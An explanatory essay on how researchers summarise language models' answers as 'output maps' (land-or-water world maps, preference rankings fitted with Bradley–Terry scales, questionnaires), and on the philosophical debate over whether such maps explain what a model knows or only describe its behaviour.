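# Explaining what a language model knows by mapping its outputs: the method, the objection and the tests

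## How a model's answers are turned into a map

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each word or word fragment that could come next. Its developers start with random internal numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusts using an enormous body of text until the model predicts well. Further training turns the model into a chatbot. Because nobody types facts into the model, there is no list of what it contains. People have to investigate to learn how much geography it has absorbed or what political leaning it has.

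The easiest way to investigate what a language model knows is to ask it questions. One answer reveals little, so researchers ask hundreds or thousands of related questions and fit the answers to a simple picture, such as a map of the world, a ranking or a dot on a political chart. This low-dimensional summary of the answers is called an *output map*. Its categories or axes, which the researcher chooses before fitting the answers, are called the *schema*. People who publish output maps often read them as descriptions of what the model knows or values, but critics dispute that reading.

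### Land or water

In August 2025 a writer who signs as henry published a literal output map on the discussion site LessWrong, under the title "How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?". The models were "blind" in that they had learned the shape of the Earth mainly from text. The exercise began with a grid of latitudes and longitudes, usually with one point every 2 degrees, which gives 180 columns and 90 rows, or 16,200 points. Because the points are evenly spaced in degrees rather than distance, neighbours in the same row are half as far apart at 60 degrees north as they are on the equator, so Siberia gets more pixels for its area than the Congo does.

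Each point then got its own prompt, which gave the coordinates and told the model to reply with only "Land" if the location was over land or "Water" if it was over water. Because each prompt was sent separately, no answer could influence the next, and the model had no access to the partly completed map. henry chose this tedious method believing that a model told to draw a world map would produce a stock caricature that had little to do with its geographical knowledge.

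The shading of the map comes from probabilities. Before a model outputs a word, it computes a probability for every item in its vocabulary, and some companies let users see the natural logarithms of these figures, called *log-probabilities*. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and the further below 0 it falls, the less likely the word. Suppose that for some point "Land" gets −0.2 and "Water" gets −1.8. These convert to probabilities of 0.819 and 0.165, which don't quite add up to 1 because other words have a little of the probability. Dividing the figure for land by the sum of the two gives 0.819 / 0.984, or about 0.83, which sets the pixel's colour. This calculation is called softmax.

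Dividing by the combined probability of "Land" and "Water" places every answer somewhere between those two categories, even when the model favours a different response. If a model put 2% on "Land", 1% on "Water" and 97% on the beginning of an apology, the pixel would still get a shade of 0.67 for land.

Log-probabilities are not available for Anthropic's Claude models and most of Google's Gemini models, so henry asked these models the same question four times, with the usual randomness switched on, and took the share of "Land" replies. Four replies allow only five shades, and a point with a true probability of 0.83 would appear as pure land nearly half the time. One Claude map uses a single reply per pixel. Some of the difference between two companies' maps may therefore come from how they were measured. The whole collection cost henry about 100 dollars, and most runs took about twenty minutes.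 Willison (2025), a software developer who writes a weblog on language models, welcomed it as a small test whose results anyone can compare at a glance. The maps can only be compared by eye, because henry decided not to score them for accuracy.

The most informative series of maps came from Qwen 2.5, a family of models that Alibaba released in several sizes. The smallest model, with 500 million parameters (the adjustable internal numbers), produced a map that was all land. The map from the 1.5-billion-parameter model had vaguely more land in the north-east than in the south-west. At 7 billion parameters, the map showed a Eurasian mass and separate blobs in roughly the right places for the Americas and Oceania. Larger versions produced maps with a recognisable Africa and South America.

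henry argued that a small model that had memorised individual places would show spikes of "Land" around cities, since the training text mentions cities most. The maps instead had large, smooth, elliptical patches, which henry took as a sign of compression, of "some internal notion of geographical distance", and of continents as units that the model had picked out. The exact question was also very unlikely to occur in the training text. This argument counts against the storage of separate points. It gives weaker support to the rest, because a small network that had fitted a crude function of two numbers would also produce smooth edges, whether or not anything inside it corresponded to a continent or a distance. One of the Qwen maps also has a cross along the points where latitude and longitude are the same number. No coastline runs there, so the cross must come from the form of the question.

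Readers also raised doubts in the comment thread. One pointed out that the training text probably included public tables of coordinates, such as GeoNames and OpenStreetMap, and suggested describing the images more modestly, as geographic patterns that survived from that text. This is consistent with the point about compression, since a network can be trained on tables and retain only their rough outline, but it makes the images somewhat less surprising.

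Another commenter cited experiments from March 2023 in which GPT-4 wrote short programs to draw the outlines of individual countries. Its drawings of New Zealand and the United Kingdom suggested that it knew more geography than its answers about coordinates did, though one drawing of Australia was a blob. A third reader noted that a person may be able to sketch the world from memory but not know what is at a given latitude and longitude. If the same is true of the model, the pixel map underestimates what it has learned.

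Systematic tests give this worry some support. *GPSBench* (2026) covers 14 models and includes questions much like henry's, such as which of six kinds of terrain lies at −27.4698, 153.0251 (urban, since the point is in Brisbane). On average, the models were 9.9 percentage points more accurate on tasks that draw on knowledge of places than on tasks that require computation with bare coordinates. The two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty for other reasons, so the gap is only suggestive. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein found that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, made the same mistakes when they reworded or translated a prompt, but often gave conflicting results for substantially different prompts that relied on the same underlying information.

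Small changes to a prompt's wording can sometimes affect the map, although henry found that the exact phrasing hardly mattered. A reader who used the same method to map the Mandelbrot set, a famous mathematical figure, with GPT-4o got a noticeably better image from an earlier prompt that should have been equivalent. The reader had not kept the wording of that prompt. Changes to the model can matter more. One OpenAI model and its chat fine-tune, a version with slightly different final training, produced such different maps that the author asked readers for explanations. One reader thought the second map looked like the first with the contrast turned up, as if something had shifted all the probabilities towards land and then sharpened them. If that is right, the two versions may contain the same geographical information and differ only in how strongly they favour one answer, but the maps alone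 can't show whether this is so.

People still read the images as more than a record of answers. FlowingData's *testing views of earth through an llms internals* (2025), which shared them with an audience interested in data graphics, even has the word "internals" in its title. The procedure uses only prompts and the probabilities of two output words, and does not examine the model's internals.

### A scale fitted to choices

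Most output maps are lists of items ranked by score. To make one, a researcher shows a model two items at a time, asks which is larger, funnier or preferable, and looks for one set of scores that would account for all the choices. The scores are a *latent variable*, a quantity that researchers don't observe but infer because it would account for many observed answers.

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work of 1929 and to its formal statement by Bradley and Terry in 1952. If item A has score a and item B has score b, then

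P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Two options with equal scores each have a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option 73%, a gap of 2 gives it 88% and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The same curve applies to the land-or-water pixel, whose log-probabilities of −0.2 and −1.8 differ by 1.6, which gives 83%. Because only the gap matters, a single score has no meaning by itself, and adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

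Fitting finds the scores that make the model's observed choices most probable. Suppose a model is repeatedly asked which of two cities has more inhabitants, and its choices give scores of 3 for Chicago, 1 for Denver and 0 for Louisville. These scores imply that the model will pick Chicago over Louisville 95% of the time, even if it has never been asked about that pair. The scale therefore predicts choices as well as summarizing them, and its predictions can be wrong. Fifty items form 1,225 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but the scale has only 49 free numbers to reproduce them. As Fang and colleagues note, no set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which the model usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

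The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a similar formula in 1927. In his version, each item's value varies along a bell curve from one occasion to the next, and the item with the higher value on that occasion is chosen. If both items have a standard deviation of 1 and their averages differ by 1, the item with the higher average is chosen 76% of the time, instead of 73%.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used Thurstone's version to make the best-known map of this kind. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They presented pairs in both orders to offset any bias toward the first option, and used an adaptive procedure to pick the most informative of the 124,750 possible pairs. For the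 largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. They argue that the better a single scale fits, the more coherent the underlying preferences are, and they conclude that large models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". The finding concerns values, and only the method carries over to knowledge, because there are no correct answers to check preferences against.

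In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven language models to compare every pair of items within sets of 50, using four wordings and both orders. Two sets had known answers (the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes), and two were matters of judgement (jokes and moral dilemmas). They then tested a rule that follows from any statistical model that places items on one scale with independent noise. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In nearly every combination of language model and task, the violations were greater than chance would produce, and they persisted when the wording and order stayed fixed.

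This conflicts less with the low cycle rate of Mazeika and colleagues than it may seem. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 70% of the time. These results contain no cycle and fit the ranking A, B, C, but one scale with independent noise cannot produce them. The studies also used different models and items, so some real disagreement may remain.

Chawla and colleagues instead fit a mixture of several scales, each accounting for a share of the answers. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, a Chinese open model, the scale with the largest share ranks Denver 41st of the 50 cities by population, while two others with shares of 29% and 12% rank it 3rd. Its true rank in the United States is 19th. A single averaged score for Denver would match neither pattern of answers. When the researchers held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers to them from the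 rest, the mixture did as well as a single scale or better in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. They use "preferences" to mean only that the behaviour can be explained *as if* such orderings had produced it, and they make no claim about mechanism. They list the lack of independent validation of the separate scales as a limitation.

The mathematics also does not determine whether the scale describes the model or the items it compares. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, a 2025 methods study, applies the same formula to models' comparisons of texts, for example of how negative a political advertisement is. It treats the scores as locations of the texts and the model as a judge. Reading a similar table as a description of the model requires a further step that the fitting does not supply.

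Maps made from questionnaires leave even less to the data, because researchers set the axes in advance. They give a model a fixed set of items, total its replies using a scoring key, and plot the totals on those axes. The political compass, for example, has an economic axis and a social one. Anyone can check the land-or-water map against the Earth's coastlines, and a bad fit can show that a one-dimensional ranking is unsuitable, but a questionnaire produces a point on its axes whatever the answers are.

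### What "the model knows" can mean

One of henry's readers noticed that many of the models had trouble separating Madagascar from the African mainland. Suppose a model answers "Land" for a point in the Mozambique Channel, the strait between them. Does the model know that there is sea there?

The model does not know the answer if knowing means answering correctly when asked in this way. A pixel records knowledge in this sense, which is easy to check.

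But the same model might answer "a strait" when asked what separates Madagascar from Africa. On a more generous reading, a model knows whatever some prompt would bring out. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, 2019) showed that a model that fails to fill in the blank in "Obama is a _ by profession" may succeed on "Obama worked as a _". Automatically generated prompts, and combinations of them, raised accuracy on a standard set of facts from 31.1% to 39.6%, so any one prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows. The same reasoning applies to today's models, though they are far stronger than those of 2019.

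*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) sets a threshold between 0.5 and 1 for the probability of the right answer. A fact is prompt-agnostic knowledge if it clears the threshold under every phrasing, unanswerable if it clears it under none, and prompt-sensitive otherwise. One successful phrasing is enough to place a fact inside the model's boundary. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a model "encodes" a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like the one in which the fact appeared in training, and "knows" it only if it answers correctly across a range of equivalent questions. The same answers about the Mozambique Channel may therefore count as knowledge under the first paper's standard but not under the second's. The first paper's standard is also hard to apply, because a failed search for the right prompt never proves that none exists, and a successful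 one may have found a prompt that lets the model guess or infer the answer.

In the most demanding sense, a model knows that the point is sea if, while it processes the coordinates, some internal state carries that information and the model uses it. *Inside-Out* (2025) asks whether models hold more factual knowledge than they express. It tests whether a classifier that reads the model's internal state picks out correct answers better than scores based on the probabilities of the model's output words. If the classifier does better, the model has "hidden knowledge" in the study's sense. This comparison tests whether the internal state carries the information, but different tools are needed to test whether the model uses it.

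### Reading and changing the inside

A model's parameters stay fixed after training, but its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, change with every prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares activations to readings from electrodes on every neuron of a brain, and likens studying a model's replies to behavioural psychology. Researchers with access to a model can record all of its activations, but the numbers have no labels, so even a complete record needs interpretation.

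A *probe* is a small separate model trained to predict a chosen property from a model's activations. In this example, a researcher would record the activations for several thousand coordinates, train the probe to tell land from sea on most of them, and test it on the rest. Researchers have used much the same method to recover geographic coordinates from activations. A probe that succeeds on new points shows that the activations contain the information in a readable form, but not that the model relies on it.

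To test whether a model relies on information in its activations, researchers have to change those activations. *Steering* means pushing them along a chosen direction, such as the one that separates land from sea, and observing how the output changes. If a push towards "sea" turns answers of "Land" into "Water", the direction has some effect on the answer. But the push may simply make the word "Water" more likely, so a convincing case would also need related answers to change correctly, such as the reply about what a ship could do at that spot.

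Steering is one form of *intervention*, a deliberate change to a single factor to see its effect. Researchers can intervene in the prompt, for example by asking in Japanese, swapping the order of two options, or describing the point as a number of miles north of Paris. This requires no special access, so it works on any commercial model. They can also keep the prompt the same and change the model's computation by intervening in its activations. Besides steering, they can copy activations from one prompt into the processing of another, for example from a prompt about Madagascar into a question about Mongolia. This normally requires a model whose internals are open to the researcher.

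The land-or-water map, the league tables and the questionnaires were made with none of these tools except changes to the prompt. Their makers chose a schema, collected answers and fitted a picture to them. The dispute is over whether such a picture explains what the model knows and why it answers as it does, or only arranges the answers in a form chosen beforehand.

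## The objection: a map of answers does not show how the answers are produced

Two models could produce the same land-or-water map in different ways. One could contain a rough outline of each continent and check whether a point falls inside it. The other could contain a long list of places on land and at sea, and give the answer for the nearest one. If the list is long enough, the maps match at every pixel, and someone who saw only the maps couldn't tell which model produced which.

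Critics of output maps make a general argument from cases like this:

1. Many different mechanisms can give the same answers.
2. An output map depends only on the answers.
3. Therefore, an output map cannot show which mechanism is at work.

This is an argument from *underdetermination*, which means that the same evidence fits several incompatible explanations. The second premise is true because researchers make these maps only from replies and output probabilities. The first premise needs support, and most of it comes from older work on automata, mental images and machine intelligence.

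The conclusion is only that a map of answers does not identify the mechanism that produces them. The much stronger claim that maps explain nothing needs an extra premise, that only a description of the mechanism can explain an answer. Someone could accept every example of different mechanisms producing the same behaviour and still reject that premise.

### Experiments on a sealed machine

In "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), the mathematician Edward F. Moore considered an experimenter who can press a machine's buttons and read its display but cannot open the case. The machine has a finite number of internal states, and the display depends on the current state. Each press moves the machine to a next state, which depends on the current state and the button pressed.

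Moore proved that no finite series of experiments can pick out one machine from all possible ones, because some other machine would have given the same readings so far and would differ later. Suppose machine A always displays 0, while machine B displays 0 at first but switches to 1 after 1,000 presses. An experimenter who stops after 900 presses can't tell them apart, and one who sees only 0s for 2,000 presses still can't rule out a machine that switches after 3,000. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can decipher a closely related kind of machine, the Mealy automaton, when the number of its states is unknown.

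Machine C alternates between two internal states and displays 0 in both, so its output always matches machine A's, even though the two work differently inside. More questions would eventually distinguish machine B from A, but they would never distinguish C from A.

The standard reply is to limit the number of states. If a machine has one button and at most 1,000 states, 1,000 presses must bring it back to an earlier state, and from there it can only repeat itself. An experimenter who has seen only zeros by then knows that every later output will also be zero. A language model is also a bounded machine, but the bound leaves more possibilities than anyone could test with prompts. Even a complete record of its behaviour would not distinguish between pairs like A and C. Moore's results therefore support the modest claim, but they do not bear on what counts as an explanation.

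### Two formats with the same reaction times

Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they argued over how people store visual images. One side held that the mind uses something like pictures, and the other that it uses *propositions*, abstract statements that can be true or false. Much of the evidence came from reaction times. When people judge whether one object is a rotated version of another, the time they take increases with the angle of rotation, often in direct proportion. This looked like evidence that they were turning a picture in their heads.

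Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, showed that a theory without pictures could easily give the same result. He considered a task in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In his picture model, the letter is a grid of ones and zeros. The mind rotates the grid by a small angle in each unit of time until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid. In his propositional model, the letter is a list of statements about its lines, their lengths and their angles to a central axis. The mind changes the stated angles by the same small amount in each unit of time. In both models, a more tilted letter takes longer to judge.

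Neither a list of statements nor a grid implies gradual rotation, so both models have to assume it. Kosslyn and Pomerantz, two supporters of imagery, complained roughly that this seems like cheating for the list, since it could apparently jump to the final angle at once. Anderson replied that a computer could also rotate a grid by 180 degrees in one step.

His general argument divides any such theory into three processes. Encoding (E) turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, transformation (T) changes the representation, and decoding (D) turns the result into a response. The response is therefore D(T(E(S))). Now let f be a rule that translates every representation into a different format, with an inverse f⁻¹ that translates it back. The new theory has these processes:

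E\*(S) = f(E(S))

T\*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))

D\*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

When E\*, T\* and D\* run in order, each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, so D\*(T\*(E\*(S))) = D(T(E(S))). The two theories give the same response to every stimulus, although they use different representations. For example, a calculator that stores 2 and 3 and multiplies them displays 6, and so does one that stores their logarithms, adds them and converts the sum back.

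The translation must not lose any distinctions, so behavioural evidence can rule out some formats. A format that recorded only the number of strokes in a letter could not mimic the grid, because it would confuse letters that the grid keeps apart. Similarly, if a language model reliably placed sea between Madagascar and Africa, its geography could not consist only of one blob per continent. A model's errors and successes can rule out representations that are too coarse, but not any that are detailed enough.

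Timing rules out more candidates, because the mimic may have to translate back and forth at every step and still keep pace with the original. Anderson avoided this problem by supposing that the mimic's parts run faster, and argued that a simpler equivalent usually exists anyway, as with the letter's angle. He conceded that better knowledge of physiology might rule out such speed-ups. In *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), Hayes-Roth accused Anderson of five fallacies and denied that the theorem supported his conclusions.

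Reaction times are less useful with language models. A typical model uses the same number of layers to produce each word, so answering "Land" takes about as long for a hard point as for an easy one. But the number of layers limits how many steps the model can carry out in sequence. A network with 30 layers can't carry out a hundred small rotations one after another before a one-word reply, so a theory that requires them must be wrong about that network.

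Anderson concluded that behaviour alone could not settle whether images are pictures or propositions, "barring decisive physiological data". He still saw value in theories built on behaviour. A theory that specifies both a representation and the processes that use it can make predictions that turn out to be wrong, and its failure also counts against every equivalent theory. He thought it was better to look for one good theory, even if others would predict the same things, than to try to choose between pictures and propositions. His argument therefore supports the claim that behaviour does not identify the representation, but his advice conflicts with the claim that a model fitted to behaviour explains nothing.

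### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block took the first premise to an extreme. He defended *psychologism*, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing behind it. His best-known example is a machine that converses using an enormous stored table, which contains a sensible reply to everything a person could say, given everything already said. The machine only looks up the conversation so far and prints the next line. Its replies could match an intelligent speaker's, but Block thought it plainly had no intelligence.

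This adds to Moore and Anderson's arguments the claim that a hidden difference in mechanism can change the right description of the behaviour. Block gives a more everyday example in another essay: the same series of arm movements is throwing if it has one mental cause and a dance to get rid of ants if it has another. Likewise, a critic may say that a correct answer shows geographical knowledge if one process produced it but not if another did.

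The obvious reply is that the table could not exist. If only ten words were sensible at each point in a conversation, there would still be 10^50 possible fifty-word messages, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Someone investigating a real system can therefore rule out a table of that size. Block's argument about the nature of intelligence is unaffected, because it needs only a machine that is possible in principle.

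Most output maps lack this protection because they are based on far fewer questions. henry's grid has 16,200 points with two possible answers each, so a table of every answer would fit into about two kilobytes. A table for all 124,750 pairs in the study by Mazeika and colleagues would need about 16 kilobytes, and even a small language model could store both tables.

Finer questions can make a plain table of the answers too large for a model to store. If researchers gave coordinates to four decimal places, there would be about 6.5 trillion points, and the table would take up roughly 810 gigabytes. The parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model usually take up about 14 gigabytes. A model of that size that answered correctly across the whole grid would have to exploit the fact that neighbouring points usually share an answer. That would rule out a plain table, but not the many ways of using the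 shape of a coastline.

Some researchers describe language models as something close to a stored table. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, discusses a well-known passage in which Bender and colleagues wrote that such models stitch together sequences of words from their training text. The passage could mean only that a model combines words according to statistics, which leaves open how it does so. It could also mean that the model retrieves stored patterns, which is a claim about mechanism that experiments can test.

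Yetman cites two such tests. In one, Li and colleagues trained a small network on written records of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained it on records that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play and tested it on ordinary games. It chose legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the best version trained without this restriction. In the other, Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty examples of numerical colour codes paired with names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The model included the right name among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole colour scheme, so that every code had the wrong name but the relations between colours stayed the same, it did so 36% of the time. Scrambling the pairs at random reduced this to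 13%.

A table of exact pairs would not give these results. A defender of the table might say that a model retrieves approximate matches instead, as a crude translator might render the unfamiliar word "kitty" with the French for "kitten" because the two words share letters. Yetman replies that such a system compares inputs with stored representations of their features, so this is one way for representations to work. That seems right, but ruling out exact tables still leaves both the outline of a continent and the list of nearest places from the start of this section. Purely behavioural tests can therefore eliminate particular mechanisms, which weakens any claim that they reveal nothing about the inside of a model, but they rarely leave only one.

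### Fitting the data and explaining it

The stronger claim, that maps explain nothing, needs a theory of explanation. Critics can take one from the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver, who in 2011 proposed a standard for explanatory models in neuroscience. Under this standard, the variables in a model must correspond to the parts, activities, properties or organisation of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon. The mathematical relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts.

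One of their main examples is an equation for finger movements. When people wag their index fingers in parallel, both to the left and then both to the right, and then speed up, they suddenly switch to moving them as mirror images. The equation captures this switch well, but its variables describe finger movements and do not correspond to any parts of the nervous system. Kaplan and Craver count it as a description of what needs explaining. Successful prediction does not change their verdict, because something can predict an event without helping to produce it, much as a falling barometer predicts a storm.

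A scale fitted to a language model's choices is in a similar position. In the example from the previous section, scores of 3 for Chicago and 0 for Louisville imply that the model will nearly always say that Chicago is larger. For the scale to meet Kaplan and Craver's standard, the model would need an internal quantity corresponding to each city's score, and its choice would have to depend causally on the difference between those quantities. The fitted scores don't rule this out, but they provide no evidence about it beyond the answers, so by this standard the scale is only a description until someone finds the corresponding parts of the model.

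Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, apply a similar standard to artificial neural networks. They want researchers to study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by finding the components that matter, working out what they do and testing this with interventions. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP could classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness, and identifying the label as the important part of the image did not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside found units that responded both to pictures of things and to their written names. This finding made the mistake easy to understand and to predict in new cases.

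The example shows what knowledge of a mechanism can add, but not that a description without one is useless. Kästner and Crook accept that more limited methods are enough to explain particular instances of a system's behaviour, and ask for more when people need to know how the whole system works. The stronger claim that output maps explain nothing follows only if Kaplan and Craver's standard covers every kind of explanation. Interpretationists would reject that premise, because they hold that a system has a belief if attributing it predicts the system's behaviour well enough.

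### The comparison with behaviourism

Recent critics have applied these older arguments to the evaluation of AI. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, traces the problem to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether their conversation can pass for a person's. Konigsberg argues that this made behaviour the only evidence that counts, and that today's benchmarks rest on the same assumption. For example, when a language model passes a medical licensing exam, people report that it can reason about medicine, although the score shows only that it gave enough correct answers.

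We could infer more from the same score if the candidate were human. Konigsberg points out that when we infer other people's inner states from their behaviour, we also rely on what we know about their nervous systems, their upbringing and the evolutionary history we share with them. None of that knowledge helps us with a machine. The same problem arises with output maps. Someone who sees recognisable continents may assume that the model produced them the way a person would, by having something like a map in mind.

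Konigsberg compares the present state of AI with *behaviourism*, the school that dominated academic psychology for much of the first half of the twentieth century. Behaviourists studied only observable behaviour and set aside internal states such as beliefs. Davies and Khakzar make the same comparison in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024). They write that behaviourism could not explain how people learn languages, solve problems or hold things in working memory, and that psychologists turned in the 1960s to mental representations and information processing. They think tools for studying the inside of neural networks now make a similar change possible in AI.

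Cognitive psychologists kept studying behaviour, which weakens the critics' comparison of output maps to behaviourism. The letter-rotation experiments belong to the new psychology, and their data consist entirely of button presses and response times. Konigsberg mentions an even earlier case, Edward Tolman's 1948 paper on "cognitive maps" in rats, which brought purpose and expectation into a supposedly behaviourist framework. The change was mainly in which hypotheses psychologists would consider. A researcher who treats an output map as a guess about a model's internal organisation, and then tries to test it, has more in common with Tolman than with the behaviourists. The comparison does fit someone who measures a model's answers and treats any question about their cause as closed.

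None of these critics asks researchers to give up behavioural evidence. Konigsberg calls it indispensable but insufficient for claims about reasoning or understanding, and Davies and Khakzar regard explanations of behaviour and studies of mechanism as complementary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what researchers know about how they do it. These positions support the modest claim. Output maps can still serve as records of which questions a model answers correctly, since that use requires no assumptions about a hidden process.

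### When an internal state counts as a representation

In the most demanding sense, "the model knows" means that the model has and uses an internal state that carries the information. Machine-learning researchers often call any internal numbers between input and output a "representation", and in that sense models trivially have representations. Yetman sets out four stricter conditions that are together enough for an internal state R to represent some feature, though he does not insist that every representation must meet them all. For a point at sea, they work as follows.

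R must carry **information** about whether the point is sea. Yetman measures this as *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another: I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z|R), where H measures uncertainty and z is the feature. If half the points are sea, the uncertainty about each is 1 bit. If a pattern in the activations gives the right answer 90% of the time, with mistakes equally common for sea and land, about 0.47 bits remain and the pattern carries about 0.53 bits. Any amount above zero is enough, so a great many internal states will meet this condition.

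**Exploitability** means that the system must be able to use that information as information about the sea. Yetman gives the example of a paper map of Toronto. A person can use it to find their way or to soak up spilled milk, but only the first use depends on what the map shows.

**Behaviour.** Using the information must enable *robust* behaviour, which survives small changes in circumstances. For a language model, such changes would include rewording the question or asking what a ship could do at that location.

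**Role.** R must play a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour, so information that is present but unused does not count. A paper map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but its owner does not use that information, so the map does not represent the ink for that person.

An output map provides evidence mainly about the behaviour condition, and that evidence is limited because each pixel usually comes from one wording of one question. To check the other three conditions, researchers have to record and change the model's activations, which raises its own problems of interpretation. Meeting all four conditions would not prove that a model knows anything, because Yetman leaves open whether representations that meet them amount to knowledge or belief.

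His account also gives a reason not to read too much into a bad map. A person who holds a good map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and the map will help explain how. Similarly, a model might have an accurate internal geography but mistake west for east when it reads the coordinates. Its output map would be a mirror image of the Earth, wrong at many points, and the accurate geography inside the model would be part of the reason.

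## The defence: behaviour can be explained at its own level

Most explanations of human behaviour would fail Kaplan and Craver's standard. A woman's belief that it will rain and her desire to stay dry can explain why she carries an umbrella, although nobody has found the parts of her brain that correspond to them. Defenders of output maps think a good description of what a language model does can likewise be an explanation, even if nobody knows how the model's parts produce the behaviour.

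### Patterns worth betting on

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this position its best-known form. He used the term *intentional stance* for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. From this stance, anyone can predict that a person will duck when someone throws a brick at them. The *physical stance* uses only the laws of physics and the state of the matter involved. Making the same prediction from it would require tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from there to the muscles, which nobody can do in practice.

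Successful prediction might still leave doubts about whether the beliefs are real. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answered with a test by which a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data. His example uses pictures of 900 black or white dots. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars, a much shorter message can describe them as ten rows, each with ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on. If a few dots have the wrong colour, the sender can add a list of exceptions.

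Errors reduce the saving. With an efficient code, the list of exceptions takes about 420 bits if one dot in ten is wrong, and about 730 bits if one in four is. If half the dots are wrong, the list takes 900 bits and the pattern has disappeared.

The same arithmetic applies to a ranking of 50 cities. Suppose a language model gives one answer for each of the 1,225 pairs. Recording the answers takes 1,225 bits, while specifying a ranking takes about 214. If a tenth of the answers go against the ranking, listing the exceptions adds about 575 bits, for a total of 789, which is still far fewer than 1,225. If a quarter do, the total is about 1,208 and the ranking saves almost nothing. A researcher who draws up a ranking can therefore be wrong that the answers follow one.

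Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Nothing in this world is hidden, and anyone who applies the rule can predict every cell perfectly. Yet a big enough grid could contain a working computer made of moving shapes, and that computer could play chess. Someone who knew this could predict which shapes would appear next by working out a good chess move, without calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

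Developers can likewise inspect every parameter and activation of a language model. The Game of Life shows that complete access to a mechanism doesn't make a higher-level description false or useless. Dennett accepted that the physical stance gives more accurate predictions, but it usually requires far too much calculation.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett disagreed, and made a second set of pictures to show why. For the first set, his program had printed clean bars and then added noise. For the second, he scattered black dots most densely around five centres, then repeatedly chose three dots in a column and gave all three the majority colour. This produced bars with fairly sharp edges, although the program had no instruction to draw a bar. The two processes leave slightly different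 edges, so a careful observer can tell the two sets apart. Dennett thought it could still be rational to ignore the difference and describe both sets as bars.

According to this defence, a model's behaviour can be explained even though it doesn't reveal the mechanism that produces it. The same map can predict the answers of the model that checks the outlines of continents and the one that looks up the nearest place.

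Kaplan and Craver would object that a falling barometer also predicts a storm without explaining it. Dennett thought patterns of belief were different, because changing what people believe changes what they do. He imagined a restaurant sign offering a free lunch. The sign's meaning affects how many people come in more than its colour or lettering does, and the same sign would have a different effect in Tokyo than in New York. Dennett's argument answers the objection only where someone has varied the belief or its cause. A researcher who has only collected answers and fitted a map to them has not yet done this.

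### What it takes to have a belief

*Interpretationism* turns the intentional stance into a definition. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use Goldstein and Lederman's statement of it, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The definition does not mention activations or any other internal state.

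In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein associate a stricter view of belief, *representationalism*, with Fodor and Fred Dretske. On this view, a model believes that there is sea between Madagascar and Africa only if it has an internal state that represents the sea there and plays the right causal role in its behaviour. Yetman's four conditions describe in detail what such a representation could be.

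On either view, beliefs can be false, so saying that a model believes something is not the same as saying that it knows it. Comparing the land-or-water map with the real coastline shows which of the supposed beliefs are true.

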